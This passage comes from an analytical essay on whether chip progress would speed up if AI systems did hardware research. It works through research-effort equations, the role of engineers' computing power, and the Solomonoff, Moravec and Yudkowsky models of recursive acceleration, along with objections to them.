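If some parts have more connections than others, the part that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost. When there is only one such part, the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. When several parts are equally hard to improve, the cost falls more smoothly. The bursts in the density of Intel's processors look more like the first pattern, though the model was not designed to explain them.

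This model leads to the research equation. If A is 1 divided by the cost and S is the number of attempts per year, then

growth rate of A = K × S × A^(−γd)

where K is a constant. The duplication parameter, λ, is 1, and the difficulty parameter, β, is γd. The design therefore determines how quickly progress gets harder, but progress still depends on the number of attempts.

Chips improved much more easily than the simplest version of the model allows. Every change affects at least one part, so d is at least 1, and with a γ of 1 the returns to research, r, cannot exceed 1. The estimate of r for transistor counts is about 5. Transistor counts are not costs, but the difference between 1 and 5 is large. This is probably partly because engineers don't try things at random. McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer who draws on science and past designs should do better than their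 model, and that γ depends partly on how effective inventors are. If abler researchers lowered γ, progress would get harder more slowly and long-run growth would rise.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether technologies with more interacting parts improve more slowly. They searched the patents of 27 technologies for six words, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", that often appear where inventors describe one part interfering with another. Technologies whose patents used these words less tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count. This accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates, which is a lot for such a crude measure but leaves most of it unexplained.

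They also give a physical reason why chips divide into independent parts more easily than engines do, drawing on work by the engineer Daniel Whitney. Chips process information with very little power, so designers can arrange circuits so that one barely affects the next. Engine parts have to pass on large amounts of power efficiently, so designers must match them to each other and deal with the resulting heat and vibration. The advantage of chips shrank once they began to overheat, because a change to one part could then affect the temperature of the others.

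In Basnet and Magee's theory, people could change how fast a technology improves. Its growth rate is the product of three factors: one for its physical scaling, the inverse of its interactions, and the rate at which science and technology as a whole produce new ideas. The first two explain why chips improve faster than engines. The third is the same for every technology, and better researchers could raise it for all of them.

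### Does research effort predict the rate?

The most direct evidence for step 3 from this line of work concerns patents. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) measured research effort by the number of patents in each of 28 technologies. The correlation between the number of patents and the improvement rate was 0.33, which was not statistically significant. The average number of citations a patent received in its first three years predicted the improvement rate much better, with a correlation of 0.76.

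This is weak evidence that effort makes no difference. With only 28 technologies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. The comparison also uses the size of the research effort, but long-run growth in the research equation depends on how fast that effort grows. A technology with 150,000 patents and one with 150 would improve at the same rate if their research effort grew equally fast and they had the same returns to research.

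Benson and Magee leave open whether effort is unimportant or patents measure it badly. Their preferred explanation is that every technology draws on a shared, growing stock of knowledge. About 90% of the citations in a typical technology's patents are to patents from other technologies. How much a technology benefits from this shared knowledge depends on its own characteristics, such as how strongly its parts interact. If this is right, abler researchers in the chip industry alone would help hardware progress less than abler researchers throughout science and engineering.

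Magee and colleagues have a better argument for step 3, because they looked at changes over time. Some of their 28 technologies improved steadily even though the number of patents did not grow exponentially. If patents track effort, the research equation implies that growth in these technologies should have slowed. But the slowdown could be hard to see. With constant effort and a β of 0.19, a technology that starts out improving 10% a year would be improving 5.7% a year after 40 years, yet a straight line on the usual logarithmic chart would still account for about 99% of the variation in its level. Part of their test for a good fit was that the line account for more than 70%, so a technology could pass that part even if its growth rate nearly halved.

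### Abler researchers with the same production

Suppose the chip industry's researchers became twice as able but its factories kept making the same number of chips each year. If all progress came from production experience, with each doubling of cumulative production bringing the same percentage improvement, the researchers' greater ability would make no difference. Progress would still slow down, because each doubling would take longer than the last.

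If the wartime results applied to chips, about half of the progress would come from production. Suppose costs had been falling 30% a year, with 15 percentage points from growing experience and 15 from everything else. If output then stayed constant, the contribution from experience would gradually fade. If the other 15 points came entirely from research and doubled along with researchers' ability, costs would eventually fall by 30% a year again. An observer who saw the same rate before and after might conclude that ability has no effect, but without the abler researchers the rate would have dropped to 15%. This example leaves out rising difficulty, which would lower both the 30% and the 15% over time.

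In McNerney and colleagues' model, progress depends on the number and quality of attempts. Researchers who could test ideas in simulation would not need more production to make more attempts, and with good judgement they would avoid many failed ones. They could also redesign chips so that fewer parts depend on each other. But if each attempt requires processing silicon in a real factory, the number of attempts per year would stay limited, and more able researchers could only make better choices about what to try.

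Ability may also affect how much people learn from a given amount of production. Lafond and colleagues cite Searle's 1945 study of American wartime shipbuilding. The rate at which costs fell varied more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that good managers cut costs more with the same experience. If abler engineers doubled w from 0.32 to 0.64, each doubling of cumulative production would lower costs by 36% instead of 20%. With constant output, each doubling would still take longer than the last, so the higher w would delay the slowdown but not prevent it.

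## Access to computing power: would chip engineers with faster computers progress faster?

Engineers design each generation of chips on computers that use the previous one. Of all the inputs in step 2, computing power rose the most. By Nordhaus's rates, a dollar bought about 50 million times as much computing in 2006 as in 1971, while research effort rose only eighteenfold. If hardware progress depended much on engineers' computers, one might expect it to have sped up enormously. Because it didn't, some people conclude that even faster computers would not change the pace either.

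### A loop that already exists

In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tim Tyler argues that Good's intelligence explosion requires only an intelligent system that improves itself, not an ultraintelligent machine. People and their computers together already form such a system, since nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Tyler expects machines to take over the remaining human tasks one at a time, so progress would already be fast by the time people were no longer involved, and it would not suddenly speed up then.

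In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding makes a similar argument with an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Naam described Intel in 2010 as a self-improving superintelligence made of people and computers. Faster chips let it run better simulations and better design software, which help it make faster chips. Yet Intel's growth slowed as it got larger.

Naam's evidence is about the growth of companies, which is a poor measure of technical progress. A firm that already sells most of the world's PC processors can't keep multiplying its sales, however fast its chips improve. The steady improvement of chips is better evidence. Harris suggested in 2008 that chips had become hundreds of times more complex while the time needed to design one stayed about the same, so the extra complexity used up the extra computing power.

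Intel's records fit this explanation. In the last stage of chip design, called tape-out, engineers turn the finished design into patterns for the factory to print. Intel's computing capacity for tape-out rose 631-fold between about 2005 and 2024 (Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues, 2025, *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy*). It doubled about every two years, the same pace as Moore's law.

The research equation can include this loop. If C is the engineers' computing power and θ is how strongly progress depends on it, then

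growth rate of A = α × S^λ × C^θ × A^(−D)

where D is how fast progress would get harder if the engineers' computers never improved. If C grows in step with A, one can replace C with A, which gives

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−(D − θ)).

This is the original equation, with β equal to D minus θ. As with accumulated knowledge, we can estimate only the combined effect, β, from the history of chips (about 0.19 if λ is 1). Growth would have been equally steady whether computers made no difference (θ = 0, D = 0.19) or a very large one (θ = 1, D = 1.19). Tyler and Naam are right that the loop exists, but we can't tell from steady growth how much engineers benefit from faster computers. To find out, one would have to change the engineers' computers and nothing else.

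### Computers from 1998 and 2018

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers in 2008 had only computers from 1998, or were given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the machines but not learn how they worked. If computing power doubles every 18 months, as he assumed, it grows by a factor of about 100 in ten years.

Yudkowsky expected "not all that much" to happen if chip engineers had faster computers. He suggested that the doubling time might be 17 months instead of 19. He did not think a lack of computing power held the engineers back, and he guessed that Intel spent little on computing power compared with salaries and factories. He invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

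Harris replied that more computing power leads to faster progress and that the relationship is probably "close to linear". For example, the slowest signal paths on a chip limit its speed, and engineers find them by simulating the physics. A better simulation lets them leave a smaller safety margin. One of Harris's colleagues had also worked out how to watch a running chip through an electron microscope. He used software written for the purpose to find the cause of manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose.

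When Yudkowsky asked for a number, Harris guessed that design cycles would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. This can't be literally true, because a two-year project would then take less than a week, and the engineers would need longer than that just to read the results.

Harris assumed that faster computers would have no effect on process development, because it involves many physical experiments, though he called this assumption very conservative. The manufacturing process determines how many transistors fit on a chip, so on this assumption Moore's law would not speed up, even by Yudkowsky's one month. Designers would instead do more with the same transistors. Harris expected much more radical designs, such as chips that keep more of their transistors busy at once (only about a tenth changed state each clock cycle). With slower computers, designers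 would leave wider safety margins and release new designs less often.

The table shows what different values of θ imply for an 18-month doubling time, with λ = 1. These are immediate effects, before faster or slower progress changes the difficulty.

| θ | Doubling time with computers 100 times faster | Doubling time with computers 100 times slower | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 17 months | 19 months | 0.20 |
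| 0.1 | 11 months | 29 months | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 6 months | 5 years | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 15 years | 0.69 |
| 1 | 5 days | 150 years | 1.19 |

Yudkowsky's guess corresponds to the first row. Harris's "close to linear" corresponds to the last, although he meant it for chip design rather than the whole industry. The last row is hard to believe, because engineers in 1998 doubled the performance of chips on a normal schedule with 1998 computers, though their chips were much simpler.

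### Why didn't Intel buy more computers?

One objection is that Intel could have bought more computing power if it was so useful. Harris answered that many processors can't in general replace a faster one. Software that divides its work among them is hard to write and even harder to change. The limit would then be serial speed, which is how fast one processor gets through steps that must be done in order. But clock speeds stopped growing around 2004, while transistor counts kept rising.

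If simulations can run in parallel on many processors, the end of clock-speed growth is not a problem for Harris's view, but then Intel should have been able to get ahead of Moore's law by spending more. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that parallel software would have had to improve at exactly the right speed to avoid both problems. Harris thought it was improving fast enough for Intel's computing power to keep growing for about ten more years. He expected trouble mainly with entirely new kinds of simulation, which require programmers to rewrite the software.

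Intel was already running simulations in parallel on a large scale. Krishnapura, Nallapa and colleagues reported in *High Performance Computing for Silicon Design* (2009), a presentation given four months after the exchange, that Intel had 65,000 servers for chip design. Each chip needed more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for several quarters, and each complex layer needed another 16,000 jobs at tape-out. Separate simulations are easy to run in parallel because they don't have to wait for each other. Serial speed still matters somewhat, since a single job can take days and engineers may need its result before deciding what to try next.

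These numbers are also evidence against Yudkowsky's guess that Intel, with 1998 computers, would simply use clusters of them at a cost that would still be an insignificant fraction of its income. Intel would have needed 6.5 million machines a hundredth as fast to match 65,000 servers, so it would more likely have run far fewer simulations. Computers ten years older would therefore probably have hurt Intel much more than computers ten years newer would have helped it.

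Yudkowsky was right that computers are a small part of Intel's costs. Intel (2025) put its entire IT spending, including office computers, at 1.6% to 2.1% of revenue from 2022 to 2024. But Intel has estimated that every dollar it spends on servers for chip design comes with about four dollars in licence fees for design software. Waiting also saves money, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Krishnapura and colleagues report that Intel's computing for chip design grew 35-fold between 2010 and 2024, while spending on it rose by only a third. And a firm gains little by finishing its designs long before the factory can make them.

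Spending gives a rough idea of θ. If Intel divides its budget sensibly, the last dollar it spends on computing adds about as much to progress as the last dollar it spends on engineers. Suppose computing, including licences, costs a tenth as much as the engineers. Then 1% more computing should help about a tenth as much as 1% more engineers, so θ is about 0.1 if λ is 1. This estimate holds only for small changes. For example, a hospital spends little on electricity and would not cure many more patients with twice as much, but it could not operate without any.

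### One month of computing in every year

Suppose a year's progress takes eleven months of human work followed by one month of computation. Researchers who did their part instantly would make the same progress in one month, which is twelve times as fast. They could go faster still only by reducing the computation, for instance by making better choices about what to simulate. If the computers were infinitely fast but the researchers were ordinary, the same progress would still take eleven months.

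If the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every two years, even a twelvefold speed-up would make it double every two months, or grow 64-fold in a year. Growth would stay at this rate as long as each generation of chips took twice as much computation to design as the last and engineers ran that computation on computers twice as fast.

Physical experiments lower the maximum speed-up. If four of the eleven months are really spent waiting for the factory to process test chips, researchers who worked instantly would still need five months to make a year's progress, a 2.4-fold speed-up. So even if computers played a small role in the past, faster researchers would not necessarily bring a large gain, because the gain depends on what fills the rest of the year.

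As a quick check on whether people are the limit, Yudkowsky suggests asking whether laboratories run all night while researchers wait idly for results. A laboratory that works from nine to five could go at least three times as fast if its researchers did not have to eat or sleep. But many laboratories do run all night, with researchers taking turns to watch the equipment, and so do chip factories.

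Intel also used at least 85% of its computing capacity in 2024, but this doesn't show that its engineers were waiting for computers. A firm that buys only as many machines as it can keep busy will have busy machines whether or not computing limits its progress. A better measure would be the share of the workday that engineers spend unable to continue until a simulation finishes. If that share were 30%, instant simulations would let them do at most 43% more work.

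### Designing and checking chips

For years the industry worried that chip designers could not keep up with the factories. In 1997 SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip makers, warned that manufacturing capability was improving by about 40% a year and design productivity by only about 20%. At those rates, a tenfold gap would open in 15 years. The ITRS's 2001 chapter on design repeated the warning. Designing and verifying a chip took months or years, compared with weeks for manufacturing it, and was much less predictable.

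The shortage never came, and Foster (2013) notes in *Why the design productivity gap never happened* that the industry "never felt the effects". This is probably partly because designers do not have to design every transistor separately. They can reuse blocks from earlier chips and fill space with memory, which repeats the same small circuit millions of times. Another part of the roadmap projected how much of a chip would be new logic, reused logic and memory if design productivity rose by only 42% per generation. It estimated that productivity would have to double with each generation to preserve designers' freedom.

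The number of transistors could therefore keep growing even when designers fell behind, but chips made less use of them. This agrees with Pillai's finding that after 2000 designers got less speed out of each new generation of transistors.

SEMATECH's figures allow another rough estimate of θ, for design alone. Between 1985 and 1995, computation per dollar grew 110% a year in Nordhaus's data. If faster computers alone caused design productivity to rise 20% a year, θ was about 0.25, and a tenfold increase in computing power made designers about 1.8 times as productive. The true value could be lower, because design software also improved, or higher, because chips became harder to design. But the estimate is far below Harris's "close to linear" and far above Yudkowsky's 0.012.

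Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people who work on chips, found that most projects are late and that about half of project time goes into verification, which means checking that a design works before manufacturing it. Even if engineers spent all of that half waiting for simulations, infinitely fast computers would only double the speed of the whole project. The real gain would be smaller, because verification also includes writing tests and tracking down the causes of errors.

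Faster simulation could also save manufacturing time. Wilson Research Group's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) found that only 14% of projects produced a working chip at the first attempt. The rest had to correct the design and manufacture it again. The 14% share was the lowest in two decades, and Siemens EDA reports a further decline since, but the longer trend is less reliable because the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024. More thorough simulation would presumably catch some design errors before manufacturing.

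No computer can test every combination of inputs to a large circuit. A circuit with 128 binary inputs has 2^128 combinations, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need about ten trillion years. Doubling the machine's speed would only let engineers fully test a circuit with one more input in the same time. Engineers therefore have to choose which cases to simulate, or prove mathematically that whole classes of errors can't occur. This means that more computing power helps engineers more if they know where to look for mistakes.

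### Calculating the masks

Computing power matters most in preparing the patterns that a factory prints. The light blurs very small features, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask, the stencil used in printing, to make the blurred image come out right. Calculating these distortions is called computational lithography. eeNews Europe's *TMSC taps Synopsys for 2nm computational lithography* reports that the masks for one chip can take 30 million hours of processor time or more. On 40,000 processors, 30 million hours of work takes about a month.

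Graphics processors have made this much faster. NVIDIA (2024) announced in March that TSMC was starting to use NVIDIA's lithography software in production, with speed-ups of 40 to 60 times, which would cut the month to less than a day. AnandTech's *NVIDIA's 'cuLitho' Computational Lithography Adopted By TSMC and Synopsys For Production Use* repeats NVIDIA's claim that 350 systems with its H100 chips can replace 40,000 with ordinary processors. The loop that Naam described is very direct here, because TSMC also manufactures NVIDIA's chips.

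The newest figure is from October 2026, when NVIDIA and Siemens announced that they had made lithography calculations up to 12 times faster by combining NVIDIA's software with Siemens's design-checking program Calibre, as Lee Hyung-doo (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. One can't multiply this figure by the earlier speed-ups, since they concern different software. All these figures are maximums from companies that sell the products. The savings in money are smaller, with TSMC's lithography costs falling by up to 50% according to Mujtaba's *TSMC Now Pays Its Biggest Customer NVIDIA, Pulling CUDA-X Into the Fab*.

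TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA cuLitho Computational Lithography Platform is Moving to Production at TSMC* calls this calculation a traditional bottleneck in bringing new generations of chips to market. If so, removing the bottleneck should bring new chips to market sooner, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a three-year development project needs six sets of masks, one after another, and the firm waits a month for each. Cutting each wait to a day would finish the project almost six months early, which makes progress about 19% faster. The gain is smaller if engineers can do other useful work while they wait.

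### Where faster computers help

It is less clear how far computing power can speed up the development of a new manufacturing process. According to NVIDIA, Jeff Wu, a director at TSMC, expects NVIDIA's chips to "expedite process development" by making simulations of manufacturing cheaper. A simulation can replace a test run in the factory, but only if engineers understand the physics well enough to trust the result.

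Intel's experience suggests that more computing power is not enough to ensure faster progress. Its computing power for chip design grew about sixfold between 2012 and 2019, but its manufacturing fell behind schedule in the same period. The delays might have been longer with less computing power, though, and design computers are only part of what process engineers use.

The table gives a rough judgement for each stage.

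| Stage | What takes the time | Likely effect of much faster computers |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | Engineers' decisions and simulations | Moderate: engineers can try more designs and leave smaller safety margins |
| Verification | Simulating, writing tests and tracing errors | Moderate: less waiting and fewer repeated trips through the factory |
| Calculating masks | Mostly computation | Large for this stage, but it is a small part of the whole |
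| Developing a manufacturing process | Mostly physical test runs | Small, unless simulations can replace many of the test runs |
| Building factories and making chips | Construction, and months of processing silicon | Very small |

The number of transistors on a chip depends mainly on the manufacturing process, so faster computers would do more to improve the performance designers get from a given number of transistors than to increase that number.

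## Researchers that run on the chips they design

Step 4 of the argument is that AI systems doing hardware research would be more of the same inputs. Even if this is right, and an AI chip engineer is exactly as good as a human one, the supply of engineers would grow differently. Research effort rose about 6.7% a year between 1971 and 2014 because firms hired more people, and it takes more than twenty years to raise and train an engineer. AI engineers run on chips, so when chips become twice as good, the same number of chips can run twice as many AI engineers, or the same engineers at twice the speed.

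AI engineers might also differ from human ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to a standard model of AI research because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. If AI systems were similarly less able than the best engineers, running more of them might not help. The calculations below mostly ignore such differences and, like step 4, treat AI engineers as extra human ones.

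### Solomonoff's model

The earliest detailed calculation is by Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Let c be the size of the research community, including AI researchers, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both are 1 at the start, when all the researchers are human. The model has two equations:

yearly increase in c = R × x

growth rate of x = k × c

In the first equation, R is the yearly spending on AI researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research ability as the whole human community's. As computing gets cheaper, the same budget buys more. In the second equation, twice as many researchers improve hardware twice as fast. Solomonoff set k to 0.173 so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years if c stays at 1.

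To combine the equations, write them as dc/dt = Rx and dx/dt = kcx. Replacing x in the second with (dc/dt)/R gives R dx/dt = kc dc/dt. Integrating both sides from the start gives R(x − 1) = k(c² − 1)/2, and therefore

dc/dt = R + k(c² − 1)/2.

The community's growth rises with the square of its size, which is enough to make it infinite at a finite date. To find the date, one adds up the time that c spends at each value from 1 to infinity:

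T = ∫₁^∞ dc / (R + k(c² − 1)/2)

| R | Solomonoff's date | Direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

Solomonoff's dates are five to seven weeks too late, but this doesn't affect the argument. A budget a hundred times smaller delays the result by only 17 years.

The middle row is Solomonoff's main scenario. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He assumed that ten thousand such machines would match the world's computer scientists. They would cost $100 billion, or about $100 million after forty more years of falling prices. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1. The research community doubles after 5.3 years, is ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9. If computing's doubling time had stayed at four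 years, the same spending would have made the community only 4.3 times as large after eleven years.

Solomonoff thought that the infinity showed where the equations would stop being valid, probably because the cost of computing could not keep falling. He still thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those eleven years.

The weak part of the model is the second equation, which is the research equation with a duplication parameter, λ, of 1 and a difficulty parameter, β, of 0. Setting β to 0 means that improvements never get harder to find. The history of chips rules this out, so anyone who cites steady growth can fairly reject the equation. But growth might still accelerate in a model where improvements get harder to find as fast as they did in the past.

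### The same loop with historical numbers

The research equation, fitted to the history of chips, allows a better calculation. With λ = 1, the eighteenfold rise in effort and steady growth of 35% a year (a logarithmic rate, like the others in this section) give a β of 0.19. Now suppose that research effort rises in proportion to chip performance, because AI systems running on the chips do the research. If A and S both start at 1, S can be replaced with A:

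growth rate of A = 0.35 × A^λ × A^(−β) = 0.35 × A^(λ − β)

When λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as chips improve. The time until the equation reaches infinity is

T = ∫₁^∞ dA / (0.35 × A^(1 + λ − β)) = 1 / (0.35 × (λ − β)).

With λ = 1 and β = 0.19, this is about 3.5 years. Growth starts at 35% a year and rises to 49% after one year, 81% after two and 231% after three. After three years chips are ten times as good as at the start, compared with 2.9 times at the old rate. Growth speeds up because each doubling of chip performance doubles the number of researchers, while the next doubling takes only 14% more effort than the last.

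Steady growth despite rising research effort is the main evidence for step 3, but in this model it implies acceleration. Growth accelerates if λ exceeds β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r, exceed 1. Bloom and colleagues' data give an r of about 5, and their lowest estimate, for Intel alone, is 2.6. When people did the research, an r of 5 only kept growth steady because the number of researchers grew much more slowly than chip performance.

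*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the same substitution for AI software, where more efficient programs let the same chips run more AI researchers, and notes that Solomonoff had used it in 1985. It also points out that an equation can fit well while a technology improves by many orders of magnitude and still fail before the date when its output becomes infinite. A result of 3.5 years therefore means that growth would speed up a lot within a few years, until something outside the model stopped it.

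The result depends on all of the following assumptions.

- **AI systems do all the research from the first day.** Together they start out exactly as productive as the human researchers they replace.
- **The AI researchers run on a fixed number of chips.** The industry replaces these with the newest chips immediately. If it also bought more chips each year, growth would accelerate sooner.
- **A chip with twice as many transistors runs twice as many AI researchers.** Since about 2000, designers have got less speed out of extra transistors. If the number of AI researchers rose only with the square root of the transistor count, the equation would take about 9 years to reach infinity.
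- **AI software does not improve.** In practice it would. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy in which several kinds of research help each other. Fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years.
- **Rising effort and rising difficulty fully explain steady growth.** The calculation also takes the eighteenfold rise in effort at face value.
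- **λ and β keep their historical values.** Research effort would grow tenfold in three years, whereas it took 43 years to grow eighteenfold. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no λ estimated from slow growth can hold for unlimited numbers of researchers, because at any time there is a limit to how many can work usefully in parallel.
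- **Nothing takes a fixed amount of calendar time.** The model has no minimum time for experiments or for building factories, and no physical limit on chips.

The choice of λ also matters greatly, because steady growth fixes only the ratio of λ to β. With λ = 0.5 and the same r, β is about 0.10 and the equation reaches infinity in about 7 years. With the defaults in the economic model *GATE* (λ = 0.14 and β = 0.0769), it takes about 45 years, and growth rises only from 35% to 45% in the first ten. If λ is 0, as step 3 requires, growth stays at 35%. A high r therefore implies that growth would accelerate if effort has any effect at all, but it doesn't determine how soon.

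### Faster researchers

In Yudkowsky's version of the model, the researchers think faster instead of becoming more numerous. Let s be the speed of computers and y the subjective time that has passed, meaning the time as the researchers experience it. Moore's law can be written as

s = e^t

where t is calendar time, measured in units of about 2.9 years so that computers double in speed every two years. Because the speed of human thought has never changed, y has always been equal to t, and s = e^y fits the same data perfectly. The number of researchers did change, so history provides at least some evidence about its effect.

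If the researchers themselves run on the computers, they experience time at a rate of s:

dy/dt = s = e^y

Dividing by e^y and integrating gives y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. If y is 0 at the start, C is 1 and computer speed is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one unit of time, or 2.9 years.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky gives a simpler version in which computers double in speed after 18 months, then after another 9, then another 4.5, and so on, becoming infinitely fast after 36 months. With the same initial doubling time, the differential equation gives only 26 months, because the researchers get faster chips continuously instead of once per doubling. Hutter calls this pattern "Solomonoff's law" and remarks that Moore's law "in a sense predicts its own break-down", by speeding up instead of slowing down.

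*Sustained Strong Recursion* compares this with giving human engineers faster computers, which Yudkowsky thought would barely matter. If researchers running on chips received chips from six doublings in the future, they would think 64 times as fast, and growth per calendar year would rise 64-fold. A problem that would have held up human engineers for ten years would hold up these researchers for about eight weeks. As they experienced time, each doubling would take as long as before.

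Robin Hanson, in a comment on the essay, called the model "extremely stark" and pointed out that a loop in which each part improves the next need not produce accelerating growth. Yudkowsky speeds up the whole economy, including the growth of its workforce, so research effort still grows 6.7% per subjective year, which offsets the rising difficulty.

If the number of researchers stays constant while their speed rises with chip performance, the research equation becomes

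growth rate of A = 0.35 × A^(1 − β).

The 1 replaces λ because someone who thinks twice as fast does not duplicate anyone else's work. The table compares the two kinds of growth, with each β chosen to fit the historical record.

| λ | β | Years to infinity if chips run more researchers | Years to infinity if chips run the same researchers faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3/4 | 0.14 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
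| 1/2 | 0.10 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 1/4 | 0.05 | 14 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0 | never | 2.9 |

In the last row, adding researchers makes no difference, as step 3 claims, yet faster researchers still produce the quickest acceleration in the table. Faster thinking would help in this way if the industry always had more people than it needed and progress depended only on how long they had been thinking. But if extra researchers made no difference because everyone was waiting for factories to produce silicon, faster thinkers would have to wait just as long, and the 2.9 years would be wrong.

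### Were faster engineers already part of the trend?

Tim Tyler objected that the engineers behind Moore's law kept becoming more capable, because their culture and machines improved even though their brains did not change. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagines a woman who photographs an IQ test with her phone, sends it to a team of paid test-solvers in India and gets an extremely high score. If tools already made engineers more capable every year, the usual growth rate already includes that effect, and there is no obvious reason to expect faster growth.

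Tyler is right that the trend includes improving tools. In the research equation, the historical β of 0.19 is the difficulty left after subtracting the help from better computers. That help was not enough to keep growth steady, so the industry also had to hire more people. If AI systems do the research, their number also rises with chip performance, which adds λ to −β. With λ = 1, the total goes from −0.19 to 0.81. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between older feedback loops, such as chips running chip-design tools, and AI systems, which also expand the research workforce.

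The objection is stronger against Yudkowsky's version. Human engineers got more computing per hour of thought every year because their computers became faster relative to their thinking. If researchers sped up together with their computers, a simulation that took an hour of their time would still take an hour of their time on faster chips. They would therefore lose whatever part of past progress came from having relatively faster tools.

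This loss depends on θ, which measures how strongly progress depends on engineers' computing power. The exponent in the equation for faster researchers falls from 1 − β to 1 − β − θ. With λ = 1/2 and θ = 0.25, the estimate from SEMATECH's figures on chip design, the equation reaches infinity in 4.4 years instead of 3.2. The acceleration disappears only if θ is above about 0.9. Jed Harris's guess that the relationship is "close to linear" would put θ near that level, but the other estimates are far below it.

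### Moravec's model and a slow start

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, models the same process with both people and computers contributing. In the model, computing speed, V, grows exponentially with the world's knowledge, W, so V = e^W. People add to knowledge at a constant rate and computers add to it in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = 1 + V. While V is small, computing speed grows exponentially over time, as in Moore's law. Once computers add most of the new knowledge, growth accelerates towards infinity.

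Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete rather than adding to it. But computing speed still becomes infinite in a finite time under the much weaker assumption that it rises with the square of knowledge, though not if it rises in direct proportion.

A second note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), explains why. In the equation dx/dt = x^p, x reaches infinity after 1/(p − 1) units of time for any p above 1. The equation with historical numbers has this form, with a p of 1.81 when λ is 1. With *GATE*'s values p is only 1.06, which is why reaching infinity takes 45 years. Moravec also found equations whose growth rate keeps rising without x ever reaching infinity, such as dx/dt = x(1 + log x). The prediction of infinity is therefore more sensitive to the exact form of the equation than the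 prediction of acceleration is.

In a 1999 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating so many computers. Another participant complained that such equations were an attempt to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. The research equation comes from that tradition, and β and λ represent the two effects Finney described. Both slow the acceleration, but they prevent it only if β is at least as large as λ.

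Moravec's mixture of people and computers is also more realistic than replacing everyone on the first day. Suppose AI systems provide 10% of research effort at first. Their number rises with chip performance, while the number of human researchers stays constant. With λ = 1 and β = 0.19,

growth rate of A = 0.35 × (0.9 + 0.1A) × A^(−0.19).

| Years since the start | Growth rate of chips |
|---|---|
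| 0 | 35% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 10 | 230% |
| about 10½ | infinite |

For the first four years, AI researchers would make up for the human researchers whom the industry no longer hired, so the growth rate would hold steady and the AI researchers would appear to make no difference. Several years of steady growth after AI systems begin to contribute would therefore be weak evidence against a later acceleration, unless AI systems were already doing a large share of the work.

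### Could difficulty keep pace with the researchers?

Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law continued on its old path past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil suggested on the spot that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence.

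With λ = 1, growth stays constant only if β is also 1, meaning that each doubling makes research half as productive. In the past, each doubling made it about 12% less productive. It would therefore take a large coincidence to keep growth constant, because the difficulty would have to start rising much faster just as AI systems took over the research. That could happen if chips approached a physical limit at the same time, but AI doing the research would not cause it.

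This exchange reflects a disagreement about method. Hanson favours the "outside view", trusting well-measured trends from similar cases more than detailed theories about the new one. Yudkowsky relies on the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a trend can change when the arrangement that produced it changes. For example, inflation and unemployment had moved in opposite directions for years, but the pattern shifted once policymakers tried to exploit it. Lucas's warning applies to AI researchers because Moore's law comes entirely from an industry of human ones. Hanson's caution applies too, since the date of any acceleration depends heavily on λ, which nobody has measured well.

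Yudkowsky also considers minds running a million times as fast as ours, which would experience a year every 31 seconds and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in 21 hours. It is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to develop their next generation of chips. But this example shows only that some increase in thinking speed would matter, and a factory that takes months to process silicon would still slow their chip development enormously.

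### An AI that matches the whole field

The 2012 forum post *Why AI may not foom* starts from the reasonable point that an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers together would make progress only as fast as they do. If AI research begins in 2000 and produces such a system in 2080, the system contains 80 years of the field's research. It then adds one more year's worth per year, an improvement of 1/80, or about 1.3%. The post calculates that the system's software would take around 58 years to double in quality (exact compounding gives about 55).

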